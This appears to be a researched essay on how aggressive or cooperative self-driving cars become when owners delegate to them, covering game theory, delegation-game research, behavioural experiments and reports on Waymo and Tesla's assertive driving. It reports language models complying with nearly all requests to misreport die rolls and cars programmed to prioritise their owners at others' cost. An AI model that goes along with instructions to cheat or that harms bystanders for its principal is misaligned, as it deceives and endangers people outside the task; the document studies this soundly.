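| | B sends an ordinary car | B sends a car that always insists |
|---|---|---|
| A sends an ordinary car | 4.01 | 5 |
| A sends a car that always insists | 0 | 401 |

Owners are also playing a game of chicken when they choose how aggressive to make their agents. Unlike the players in the original game, they need not choose at the same moment, so if one company reaches a city first with visibly aggressive cars, later arrivals may have no better option than to yield. A misjudgment also does far more harm, because while two ordinary cars very rarely clash, two fleets of aggressive cars clash every time they meet until an owner changes the setting.

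Because of that second difference, two fleets are unlikely to stay this aggressive where clashes cause crashes. Where a clash causes a delay of only 4.5 seconds, owners don't need to exaggerate their cars' aggression, because ordinary cars already insist every time. Exaggerated aggression is most tempting where a clash is worse than waiting but not bad enough to frighten the owner.

### Using visible settings to cooperate

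Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, proved a much broader result for games in which each player hires an agent and everybody knows the terms of every contract. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The right contracts can make any Pareto optimal outcome of the original game the only equilibrium of the game with agents.

On the narrow street, A always going first, B always going first, and the two taking turns are all Pareto optimal. Visible delegation can therefore support either bullying or cooperation, depending on which contracts the owners write.

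Here is a simple contract of the cooperative kind. Let a clash cost 4.5 seconds, so that ordinary cars are stuck in an aggressive equilibrium. Each company programs its cars to take turns with any car that carries the same setting, and to insist against all others. Two such companies lose 2.5 seconds per meeting. A company that switched to plain insisting would lose 4.5, and one that switched to yielding would lose 5, so neither wants to change. The first company to adopt the setting takes no risk either, since it loses 4.5 seconds against insistent rivals just as it did before. (Universal insistence is still an equilibrium in this simple version, because a company gains nothing by being the only one to adopt the new setting.)

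Everything depends on each car recognising the other's setting and being right about it.

### When rivals can't see the setting

If A makes its car always insist without B knowing, B's car still insists in 1 per cent of meetings, as it would against an ordinary car. A's car again loses 401 seconds in each clash. It therefore loses 401 seconds in one meeting out of 100 and nothing in the others, an average of 4.01 seconds, which is the same as an ordinary car. Aggression helped A only because B responded by no longer contesting the street, and B can't respond to a change it doesn't know about.

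Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, studied contracts in general and found that hidden ones don't work as commitments if everyone knows that the owner can get the agent to do exactly what the owner wants, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. When these conditions fail, hidden contracts can work as commitments to some extent. The first result seems more applicable to cars, since software has no desire for leisure that its owner has to overcome.

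Rivals can often work out a car's setting from its behaviour. A car that insisted 1 per cent of the time would insist in both of its first two meetings only once in 10,000 cases, so a rival that saw this would have good reason to suspect that the car always insists. But a rival might need several hundred meetings to notice that a fleet had gone from insisting 1 per cent of the time to 2 per cent. Extreme aggression is therefore hard to hide, which helps an owner who wants rivals to know about it.

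A's strategy also depends on B responding to it, and works best against competitors that can recognise A's cars and adapt to them. If B's software treats every vehicle alike, or B updates it only once a year, A's aggressive fleet will keep losing 4.01 seconds per meeting, whatever its reputation.

### When owners can change the setting later

A company can usually change its cars' behaviour with a software update, which makes threats less believable. Suppose A's fleet always insists, and B responds by making its own fleet insist too. A now loses 401 seconds per meeting and could cut that to 5 by making its fleet less insistent. If B expects A to do this, B has a reason to hold out. A has the same reason to wait for B, so each company waits for the other to give in, like two stopped cars. A setting is a stronger commitment if changing it is slow or expensive, for example because the company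 has to repeat months of safety testing.

Cooperative settings have a similar weakness. Suppose two companies have agreed to take turns, but one secretly makes its cars always insist. If each side loses 4.5 seconds in a clash, the cheating company loses nothing when the other side yields and 4.5 seconds when the other side takes its own turn. Its average loss is 2.25 seconds, compared with 2.5 under the agreement, while its partner's average loss rises from 2.5 seconds to 4.75. The gain from cheating is small and lasts only until the partner notices and goes back to insisting, so even a modest chance of detection should be enough to protect the agreement. If each side loses 401 seconds in a clash, the company has no incentive to cheat.

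Owners can find it easier to cooperate if they are able to revise their agents' settings before the agents meet. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines two competing firms whose owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts before the final terms become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, and renegotiation adds possible equilibria, including the one that maximises the firms' joint profit. The owners can hold each other to that equilibrium by threatening to play the less profitable one that arises without renegotiation.

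When two firms agree on how much to produce, they raise their joint profit at their customers' expense. If two robotaxi companies agreed to take turns, they would mostly save time without taking it from anyone else. But they could also agree to yield to each other and push in front of everyone else, so cooperation between owners is not necessarily good for other road users.

### Loyal agents can still harm their owners

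An owner may be disappointed because its car didn't do what the owner wanted, or because the car did exactly what the owner wanted and the result was still poor. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) calls the first a problem of control and the second a problem of cooperation.

They defined a delegation game as a set of possible actions with two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals they act for. In their example, two AVs each choose between the motorway, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beachfront road. Control fails if a car takes the motorway when its passenger would have preferred the view. If both passengers share their cars' preferences, each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and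 get 3. They would average 4 if they took different roads and swapped on alternate days.

Sourbut and colleagues divided each problem into one of alignment and one of capability, which gives four measures that each run from 0 to 1:

- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its owner's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are exactly opposed.
- **Individual capability** is the share of the attainable payoff that an agent secures, given what the others do.
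- **Collective alignment** measures how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that cares about everyone's total welfare.
- **Collective capability** measures how far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards the best result possible for the group.

Even perfect control over their agents does little to guarantee owners a good outcome. Sourbut and colleagues proved that in some games with two players and two actions, the only equilibrium wastes almost the whole range of possible welfare, although both agents share their owners' preferences and never make a mistake. On the narrow street, where a clash causes a 4.5-second delay, the waste is 40 per cent of the range. Sourbut and colleagues also constructed games in which the waste approaches 100 per cent even as the agents' preferences become almost identical.

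Their main theorem sets an upper limit on how far the owners' average welfare can fall short of the best possible:

shortfall ≤ M + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

M is the loss from agents whose preferences differ from their owners', and it is zero when individual alignment is perfect. The agents' average welfare is w* at its best, w₀ in the worst equilibrium between agents that make no mistakes, and wₑ in the worst case when they can make mistakes. CC is collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' units into the owners', and R corrects for differences between the agents' units.

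For two loyal and flawless cars on the narrow street, M and R are zero, r is 1, and w₀ equals wₑ. If a car loses 4.5 seconds in a clash, w₀ is −4.5 and w* is −2.5, so the limit is (1 − CC) × 2 seconds per car. Because the cars are already loyal and flawless, only a better way of settling who goes first can reduce this limit.

Owners can also be aggressive by inflating the units in which their cars measure losses. Suppose rival companies agree that the car with more to lose from waiting goes first. An owner could make its car count every second as ten, and the car would then go ahead of a rival whose passenger really was late for a flight. The car still ranks outcomes for itself in the same order, so it still scores 1 for individual alignment. For this reason, Sourbut and colleagues noted that perfect alignment and perfect capabilities don't guarantee the highest total welfare for the owners.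 They guarantee only that no owner could do better without another doing worse.

Sourbut and colleagues generated 25 random games at a time, most with about ten possible outcomes. They fixed three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The owners' welfare rose with each measure, and alignment mattered more than capability in these small games, where coordinating was easy. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theoretical limits became looser. In a separate test on 100 random games, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability from limited observations. Random games needn't resemble traffic, so the ranking of the four measures may not hold for self-driving cars.

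Sourbut and colleagues did not focus on how owners respond to one another's choice of agent, which is the subject of strategic delegation. In their terms, A's tough car is a control problem that A created on purpose. The car's objective ranks a 401-second clash slightly above waiting, but its owner's preferences do not. The car scores about 0.42 for alignment with its owner on the version of the measure they used in their experiments. A company's testers could therefore find that its car ignores the owner's interests in a clash, and the company could reasonably reply that it built the car that way to serve those interests.

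### Does aggression pay on a racetrack?

*Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (Pustilnik, Loquercio and Borrelli, 2025) measured the advantage of aggression in simulation. Two small cars raced on an L-shaped track, and a shared rule kept them at least 0.4 metres apart. Every tenth of a second, each car predicted the next second of the race and computed a plan for both cars in which neither could do better by changing only its own part.

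Many such plans exist because the rule doesn't specify which car must move aside. Each car's plan gives the rule a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. Racing software normally assumes that this weight is the same for both cars, which picks out a single plan. Pustilnik and colleagues let the weights differ. A car with a lower weight leaves more of the avoiding to its opponent, which they interpreted as aggressiveness.

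The trailing car started 1.5 to 1.75 metres behind, had a top speed of 3 metres per second against the leader's 2.85, and had two seconds to overtake. It overtook in 43 per cent of 100 races when both cars planned with equal prices, and in 54 per cent when its price was one twentieth of its opponent's. If the two sets of races were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight, so the result is suggestive but not firm.

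The leading car also kept assuming that both cars were equally aggressive, so it never became more aggressive in response. Pustilnik and colleagues did not race two aggressive cars against each other, but they guessed that the best win rate would not be much above 54 per cent if they did. They pointed out that a real car would have to estimate its opponent's aggressiveness and adjust to it to avoid crashing. Planning on the other car moving aside would not work if both cars did it.

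Racing differs from traffic because each racing car tries to maximise its lead, so delaying the opponent by a second is worth as much as saving a second. If we score the narrow street this way, a car that insists while the other yields gains a 5-second lead, and the lead is zero if both insist or both yield. Insisting is then the better move however bad the clash is, because a clash sets both cars back equally and leaves the lead unchanged.

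A robotaxi company might gain from delaying a competitor's cars if slower trips drive away the competitor's customers, whereas a passenger on the way to work gains nothing from a stranger's delay. Suppose an owner counts each second that a rival loses as a gain of w seconds. If the rival insists, the owner's net loss is P(1 − w) seconds if its own car also insists and 5 seconds if it yields, where P is the number of seconds each car loses in a clash. Insisting is therefore better when w is greater than 1 − 5/P. If each car loses 401 seconds in a clash, w has to be almost 0.99, which means the owner values the rival's losses nearly as much as it minds its own. If each loses 5.5 seconds, a w of 0.1 is enough. Even a slight interest in slowing competitors could thus turn a mild game of chicken into a prisoner's dilemma.

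### What people choose when they program a machine

The analysis so far assumes that owners care only about saving time. Real people may be kinder, and there is some evidence that they become kinder still when they give instructions in advance.

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) reports five experiments with 1,225 volunteers. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first, in which 96 Americans recruited online each played a prisoner's dilemma with three others. Whenever their simulated car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off for the sake of the environment. Half decided on the spot and half programmed the car beforehand, and the situation came up ten times. Those who programmed the car were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning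 off.

Gratch told the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, in *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), that the researchers had expected AI representatives to make people more selfish, based on earlier work with human intermediaries. They attribute the opposite result to short-term rewards being less prominent in people's minds when they decide ahead of time. Carne's *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that in later experiments the effect persisted when participants could reprogram the car during the game, and also appeared in an abstract version with no cars. But participants also adjusted their programs in response to how their counterparts had behaved, so owners who start out generous may not stay that way if they keep meeting aggressive cars.

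Other experiments point in the same direction. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) found in four earlier experiments that people made fairer decisions in bargaining tasks when they acted through a programmed agent. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* tested groups whose members had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Groups succeeded more often when people delegated to an artificial agent, although the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed humans and agents. In their review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) suggested that delegation works as a commitment here too, because it stops people from reacting emotionally halfway through. They also reported that members' gains were very unequal, and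 that most participants said afterwards they would rather play for themselves.

In a contest for road space, the main reason for an owner to choose an aggressive agent is that the other side gives way to it. None of these tasks includes that incentive. Someone who runs the air conditioning benefits at the group's expense, but doesn't make anyone else back down.

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied a situation closer to the narrow street in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. They put 300 people in pairs and had them use the internet to drive small robot cars towards each other along a single road. The sooner a driver reached the far end, the more money they earned, up to $1.50 a round for ten rounds. Leaving the road to let the other car through cut a driver's speed by 75 per cent.

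When people drove without assistance, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6 per cent of rounds, and pairs crashed in 10.7 per cent. Shirado and colleagues gave some pairs automatic steering, which swerved both cars off the road at the last moment. With this steering, one driver gave way to the other in only 4.7 per cent of rounds, and no pair took turns. With automatic braking, which stopped the car once and then let the driver decide what to do, one driver gave way to the other in 48.6 per cent of rounds.

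The difference fits the payoffs. With automatic steering alone, a driver who went straight lost no more than one who gave way, whatever the other driver did, so the game became a prisoner's dilemma. When Shirado and colleagues combined the two systems, the cars slowed sharply before swerving, so drivers lost more by going straight than by giving way. People then behaved much as they did with automatic braking alone. This is good experimental support for the idea that how much people lose in a clash, compared with yielding, determines whether they give way. In a further experiment, the harm automatic steering did to how drivers treated each other persisted after the researchers switched it off.

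This experiment doesn't contradict de Melo's finding about advance programming, because its drivers controlled their cars from moment to moment. But it suggests that any generosity people show when programming a car may weaken once the car protects them from the consequences of insisting on their own way.

### Letting the machine do the dirty work

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that delegation made people behave worse. Their participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the task to a simple program. A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional, and about half chose to delegate. The results were very similar:

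| How the participant acted | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they could ask for profit without explicitly asking for a lie. Köbis and colleagues argued that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong.

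A driving setting can be vague in the same way. Someone who selects "hurry" doesn't have to say whom the car should cut off, and neither does an engineer who tells a learning system to minimise trip time. But people in de Melo's experiments had to state whether the air conditioning would be on. This difference may explain part of the disagreement between the two sets of results, but not all of it, since people in Köbis's experiments were less honest even when they wrote explicit rules. Temptation is probably the other reason, because programming a car in advance distances people from the emotion of the moment, whereas reporting a die roll on a screen involves little emotion to begin with.

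Köbis and colleagues also let people choose an agent based on how it had reported past rolls. People preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles an owner choosing an agent for its temperament.

Human agents were a partial safeguard against cheating. They complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of principals' requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. These language models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness were much less effective.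 Similarly, a chauffeur may refuse to bully other drivers, but a self-driving car would need a specific limit programmed into it.

Köbis and colleagues acknowledged that neither die rolling nor their other task, a tax-evasion game, has a social component. In both tasks, there is no opponent who can see the cheating and retaliate. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* covers games between people. When participants could secretly delegate decisions to a language model, they delegated about 41 per cent of them, and average payoffs were about the same as when everyone knew they were playing with a human. But participants didn't choose the model's temperament, so the result is weak evidence about whether owners would choose an aggressive agent.

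### Who holds the setting?

De Melo and his co-authors studied people who programmed their own cars. De Melo pointed out that in practice, governments, manufacturers and the people who control the vehicles may share decisions about programming, and that their interests compete.

A passenger in a hurry has the weakest strategic reason to choose an aggressive setting, because other cars can't know about a choice made for a single trip. If they treat the car as an ordinary member of its fleet and a crash delays the passenger by 401 seconds, the passenger loses an average of 4.01 seconds per meeting with or without the setting. But an aggressive car would get through without delay in 99 of 100 meetings and crash in one, so someone who had made only twenty such trips would probably think the setting worked well. Demand for aggressive settings could be strong even though they save no time on average.

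A robotaxi operator collects data from its whole fleet, so it sees the crashes as well as the quick trips and should be less likely than a passenger to underestimate the risks of aggressive driving. But it also has more to gain from deliberate aggression, because rivals can learn to recognise its cars and give way to them.

A manufacturer that sells cars to private owners can let them choose how assertively their cars drive, as Tesla does with its driving profiles. Assertive options may help it sell cars, while its customers and the people they meet on the road bear most of the consequences of clashes, unless the law fixes the setting or makes the manufacturer liable.

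Even when customers make the final choice, the manufacturer influences it through the default. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, a Chinese study, confirmed that people cooperated more when they programmed an AV in advance than when they dealt with others directly. It also tested a system that made an initial choice, which participants could change. Participants' final choices were more cooperative when the system's initial choices were more cooperative.

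## Have robotaxi fleets become more aggressive?

Since 2025, Waymo and Tesla have both moved towards pushier driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, made its robotaxis more assertive. Tesla gave the people who supervise its driving software more styles to choose from, including a fast one called Mad Max. Either change could be part of an escalation only if the company was responding to how another company's cars behaved.

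### Waymo's assertive turn

Waymo's cars were once known for letting everyone else go first. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop at the same time, the Waymo would reliably wait.

By June 2025, Waymos had started to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had almost cleared the road. Many human drivers do the same, although it is technically illegal. The San Francisco news site SFist (2025) reported the change, relaying a San Francisco Chronicle story in which William Riggs, an engineering professor who had been documenting the cars' behaviour, took a reporter on a ride.

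Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, collected more examples that December:

- Two Waymos changed lanes together in a tunnel where the driver behind had never seen anyone do so.
- A Waymo at a four-way stop set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting for its own turn. Seconds later it changed lanes without signalling.
- A Waymo began accelerating towards a crosswalk as soon as a pedestrian had passed the front of the car.
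- Police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn.

These anecdotes come from people who noticed something unusual, so they don't show how often the cars drive this way. Waymo's own confirmation is stronger evidence. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management there, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. As an example, he said that human drivers would go around a delivery truck stopped in the road, even if that meant crossing a double yellow line, and that Waymos would now do the same.

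More assertive driving doesn't always delay other people. Going around the truck helps the passenger and everyone queuing behind. Setting off alongside a neighbouring car at a four-way stop may delay nobody, since the cross traffic has to wait for that car anyway. Changing lanes without signalling saves the Waymo no time, but makes it harder for other drivers to predict what it will do. Of Bindley's examples, the one at the crosswalk most clearly shifts a burden to another person, who may feel hurried or alarmed.

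Illegal manoeuvres are also an uncertain sign of aggression. According to The Austin Chronicle, the school district in Austin wrote in November 2025 that Waymos had passed stopped school buses 19 times that school year, once only moments after a student had crossed. That is dangerous, but a car may pass a bus because its software misread the situation, even if no setting puts speed ahead of the child's safety. Waymo told Bindley that it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road. Ludwick, who would not discuss individual incidents, added that the rules can conflict.

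### What the safety figures can tell us

When Bindley's article appeared, Waymo reported that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. Its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver by then. By November 2026, the figure had risen to 95 per cent over 271 million miles, according to *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026). Waymo estimates that at least 841 people had avoided injury by the end of June 2026 because its cars were driving instead of humans.

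Both percentages are cumulative. If Waymo calculated them the same way, the miles it added after the first figure must have been safer, relative to human driving, than the earlier miles. This is evidence that assertive driving didn't make the cars much more dangerous. It doesn't show that assertiveness made them safer, because Waymo also expanded to new cities and changed its software in other ways over the same period.

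David Margines, another Waymo product director, made that stronger claim. He told the Chronicle that an assertive driver is more predictable and does what other people on the road expect. SFist noted that it had not seen the data behind the claim. The reasoning is plausible, but testing it would require comparing similar trips before and after the change.

Crash figures would also not include the narrow-street kind of aggression, in which reliable brakes prevent a crash but other people lose time. To detect this, Waymo or a regulator would have to count how often other road users brake hard for a Waymo and measure how much time they lose.

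### Too cautious at the same time

Waymo's cars still got stuck after they became more assertive. In December 2025, the same month as Bindley's article, a power cut in San Francisco left groups of them stalled around the city, and Waymo briefly suspended its service, Motor1 reported.

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. The car was going to pick up a passenger nearby, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). The ambulance driver had to find another route, but The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that this did not significantly hinder the emergency response. A police officer got into the Waymo and drove it to a nearby garage. The car blocked the ambulance by standing still, so a less aggressive driving setting would not have helped.

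Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, described an even clearer case of excessive caution that November. A driver in San Francisco came across 23 Waymos lined up behind an apparently double-parked van, which they would not cross a double solid line to pass. Ludwick had said the cars could now handle a very similar situation. The same video shows a Waymo at a faulty railway barrier that kept opening and closing. Other drivers carefully went around both the barrier and the Waymo, which finally turned into a parking space.

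So the fleet has not moved steadily from timid to aggressive. A Waymo may take its turn briskly at a familiar junction and still freeze when it meets something unusual. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August, when the company was operating in 15 US cities, that its cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for. A larger fleet will also produce more such incidents even if each car drives as before, so a growing number of videos is weak evidence that the cars' behavior has changed.

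### Tesla lets the driver choose

Tesla's system for private owners, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can steer, brake and navigate, but a driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla tells drivers in its manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, "You are driving Model S at all times." These cars are therefore not robotaxis, and their drivers remain responsible for what the cars do.

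The driver chooses one of five speed profiles:

| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth | Stays below the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

The software sets the speed based on the chosen profile, posted limits, the speed of surrounding vehicles, navigation data and past data from other Teslas. More assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds, according to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.16*.

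These descriptions cover speed and lane changes, but not which car gives way when two are heading for the same space. A car that changes lanes more often will compete for more gaps, so Mad Max probably leads to more contests, but the label doesn't show how the car behaves in each one. On the narrow street, which car gives way may depend on the human driver. Tesla's manual lists narrow roads with oncoming cars among the situations where the driver may have to intervene.

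Tesla has offered aggressive driving settings for years. According to Electrek's *Tesla brings back ‘Mad Max’ ‘Full Self-Driving’ mode that ignores speed limits*, it first used the name Mad Max in 2018, for a more aggressive lane-changing setting in an earlier driver-assistance system. A later test version of Full Self-Driving had profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. According to Tesla's description, quoted by InsideEVs, Assertive followed other cars more closely, stayed in passing lanes and might roll through stop signs, as might Average. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), made Tesla recall the software over its rolling stops. By October 2024 the choices were Chill, Standard and Hurry, according to Tesla North's *2024.32.30 Release Notes* (2024).

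In October 2025 Tesla added a driving mode at each end of its existing range, first the more cautious Sloth and then the more aggressive Mad Max. Electrek reported that within a day of Mad Max's release, people had seen cars using it roll through stop signs and exceed the speed limit by more than 15 miles per hour.

### The federal inquiry

NHTSA was already investigating the software when Mad Max returned. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) records that the inquiry opened on 7 October 2025 and covered possible traffic violations by an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The agency was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and then crashed into other vehicles. All of these reports came before the new mode, so they cannot be evidence about it.

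Later that month, NHTSA said it was also seeking information from Tesla about Mad Max. Reuters reported that the agency said the human behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. Tesla did not immediately comment, but it reposted a message recommending the mode to people who were running late.

By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports that companies are required to file and four media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla for data on violations involving red lights, opposing lanes, turn lanes and railway crossings. It also asked whether the software warned drivers clearly and early enough for them to intervene. Warnings matter for responsibility because a driver can't correct a manoeuvre that begins without one.

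Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some of them to 23 February. According to Electrek, the inquiry was still open in March, when the agency stepped up a separate investigation into how the software performs in poor visibility.

Mad Max was still among the driving profiles in a 2026 release, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7*. By then, the release notes also said that the driver is responsible for controlling the vehicle's speed at all times. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reported in January that Tesla had made the default profile milder, and the manual now gives Sloth as the default. Once a driver picks another profile, the car remembers it for later trips, so one choice made in a hurry could affect how the car drives for months.

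### Two standoffs in Austin

Driverless cars from different companies have no human at the wheel to settle who goes first. The best-known example is the October 2026 standoff between a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab. The three cars got stuck on one road and none gave way, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026).

The Waymo and the Zoox met head-on in a street with parked cars on both sides, and the Cybercab became involved. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept inching forward and did not give way. The Cybercab tried to reverse to make room, but the street was still blocked after it had moved back and forth several times. The report does not describe any movement by the Zoox or how the standoff ended.

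The Waymo may not have been the aggressor. Human drivers also inch forward to show that they intend to go, so its creeping could have been an attempt to settle the order. One car reportedly pressed on while another backed up, which should have settled who went first, but no car got through. The Cybercab may have had too little room, the Zoox may have been in the way, or the cars may have kept reacting to each other's latest movement. The cars had no way to exchange messages about who should go first, and we would need their logs to know what each was trying to do.

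In the second incident, in early November, Chase Dowling was riding in a Cybercab in Austin when a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with his car. Another Waymo came up behind and boxed the Cybercab in. Alvarez reported this from Dowling's posts and photographs, which do not show which car moved first or how they got free.

Neither side needed to be aggressive for this to happen. The first Waymo was in the wrong place, and the Cybercab could not have reversed even if its software was designed to yield. The second Waymo may simply have been following the road. The same kind of traffic jam could involve three cars from one company, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

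These incidents are deadlocks, and neither account shows that aggression caused them. The accounts also don't include how often cars from different companies passed each other smoothly, which people have little reason to film. Cars from different companies are meeting more often. Waymo had about 250 cars in Austin at the time of the October standoff, and Alvarez reported that Tesla's registered robotaxi fleet in Texas had passed 1,000. If two companies both double their fleets on the same streets, their cars should meet about four times as often, so standoffs could become more common even if the chance of one in any given meeting stays the same.

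### Why did the cars change?

At least four explanations could account for Waymo's assertive turn, and more than one may be right. They lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Correcting excessive caution | The cars change most where they used to hesitate, and other road users save time too |
| Imitating human drivers | The cars pick up human habits, including some that are illegal or useless |
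| Pressure for faster trips | The cars save their passengers time even when this delays other people |
| Responding to rival AVs | The change follows the arrival of rivals and is strongest in encounters with them |

The first explanation, that Waymo was correcting excessive caution, has good support. A car that always yields can get stuck, as in the freezing robot problem, and Waymo's cars did get stuck. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger whom Bindley interviewed, used to avoid taking Waymos downtown and once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now thinks they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, or better. Ludwick's explanation and the changes at four-way stops also fit. But correcting caution doesn't explain an illegal U-turn or a missing signal, neither of which helps other traffic move.

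Imitation would explain those lapses more easily. Software that learns from recordings of human driving may pick up bad habits along with useful ones, without any engineer having asked for them. This would be compatible with Waymo's denial that it set out to make its cars bend the rules. But engineers could also have deliberately tuned the cars to drive more like humans. Margines said Waymo's engineers had been testing various behaviours to make the rides less frustrating, which sounds more like tuning. The cars' behaviour on the street isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, and an isolated missed signal might just be a bug.

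The case for imitation is more direct for Tesla, at least for speed, because its software uses past data from other Teslas and adjusts to the traffic around it. Speeds could therefore drift up slowly without any contest between companies. If the past data include trips in the Hurry and Mad Max profiles, drivers who choose those profiles could cause other Teslas to drive faster later. Whether this happens depends on how Tesla weighs the data against speed limits and the chosen profile.

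Waymo's own statements point to pressure for faster trips. Margines said the company wanted passengers to arrive a bit quicker, and Ludwick linked assertiveness to growth. Waymo quadrupled its trips in 2025, and its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, predicted more than a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). A fleet that spends less time waiting can carry more passengers with the same number of cars. Tesla appeals to the same wish for speed when it recommends Mad Max to people running late, although the driver chooses whether to use it.

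This explanation is hard to separate from the first, because a car that stops hesitating usually helps both its own passenger and the traffic behind it. Cases in which the passenger gains and somebody else loses would help tell the two apart. The crosswalk incidents come closest, but a few anecdotes can't show whether Waymo generally accepts such trade-offs. Growth can also encourage caution, since a company entering many new cities has more to lose from a highly publicised injury.

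There is much less evidence that Waymo made its cars more assertive in response to rival AVs. Neither Margines nor Ludwick mentioned rival robotaxis when they explained the change, and the behaviour that passengers and bystanders described involved human drivers and pedestrians. Zoox's robotaxis didn't arrive on Austin's streets until March 2026, and the Cybercab opened to the public there in September, long after the first reports of assertive Waymos in San Francisco. Waymo could have been preparing for competition, but it had good reasons to make the change even without competition.

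Tesla's Mad Max profile is weak evidence of escalation, even though Tesla introduced it about four months after the first reports about Waymo. Tesla had used the name seven years earlier, and it added a slower profile, Sloth, in the same month. It would also have had little reason to make Sloth the default if it wanted its cars to stand up to Waymo's.

Competition for customers may still have played an indirect part. Jeffries compared her Waymo with an Uber, and a robotaxi company can lose customers to human drivers if its cars are slow. This could push every fleet towards assertive driving even if their cars never met.

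Researchers could use the staggered robotaxi launches in Austin to test whether Waymo's cars responded to rivals. Waymo began paid service there in March 2025, a year before Zoox's cars arrived. Researchers should be able to measure from Waymo's driving logs how often its cars gave way in similar situations before and after each rival's launch. They could then compare the trend with the same months in a city where Waymo had no robotaxi competitors. If its cars gave way less often in both cities at the same time, a general software update would be the more likely cause.

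That comparison would miss an update that Waymo sent to every city because of trouble in one. A second comparison, within Austin, would help. If Waymos yield less often to a Cybercab than to a human driver in the same position, and the difference grows as the two fleets meet more often, that would be much stronger evidence of escalation than any video of cars stuck in a street.

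## Can courtesy be programmed, and does it survive rivals without it?

Engineers can make a car pushy just by making it better at predicting how people will react to it, even if its owner never chose an aggressive setting and the car never met a rival.

### How a planner comes to cut in

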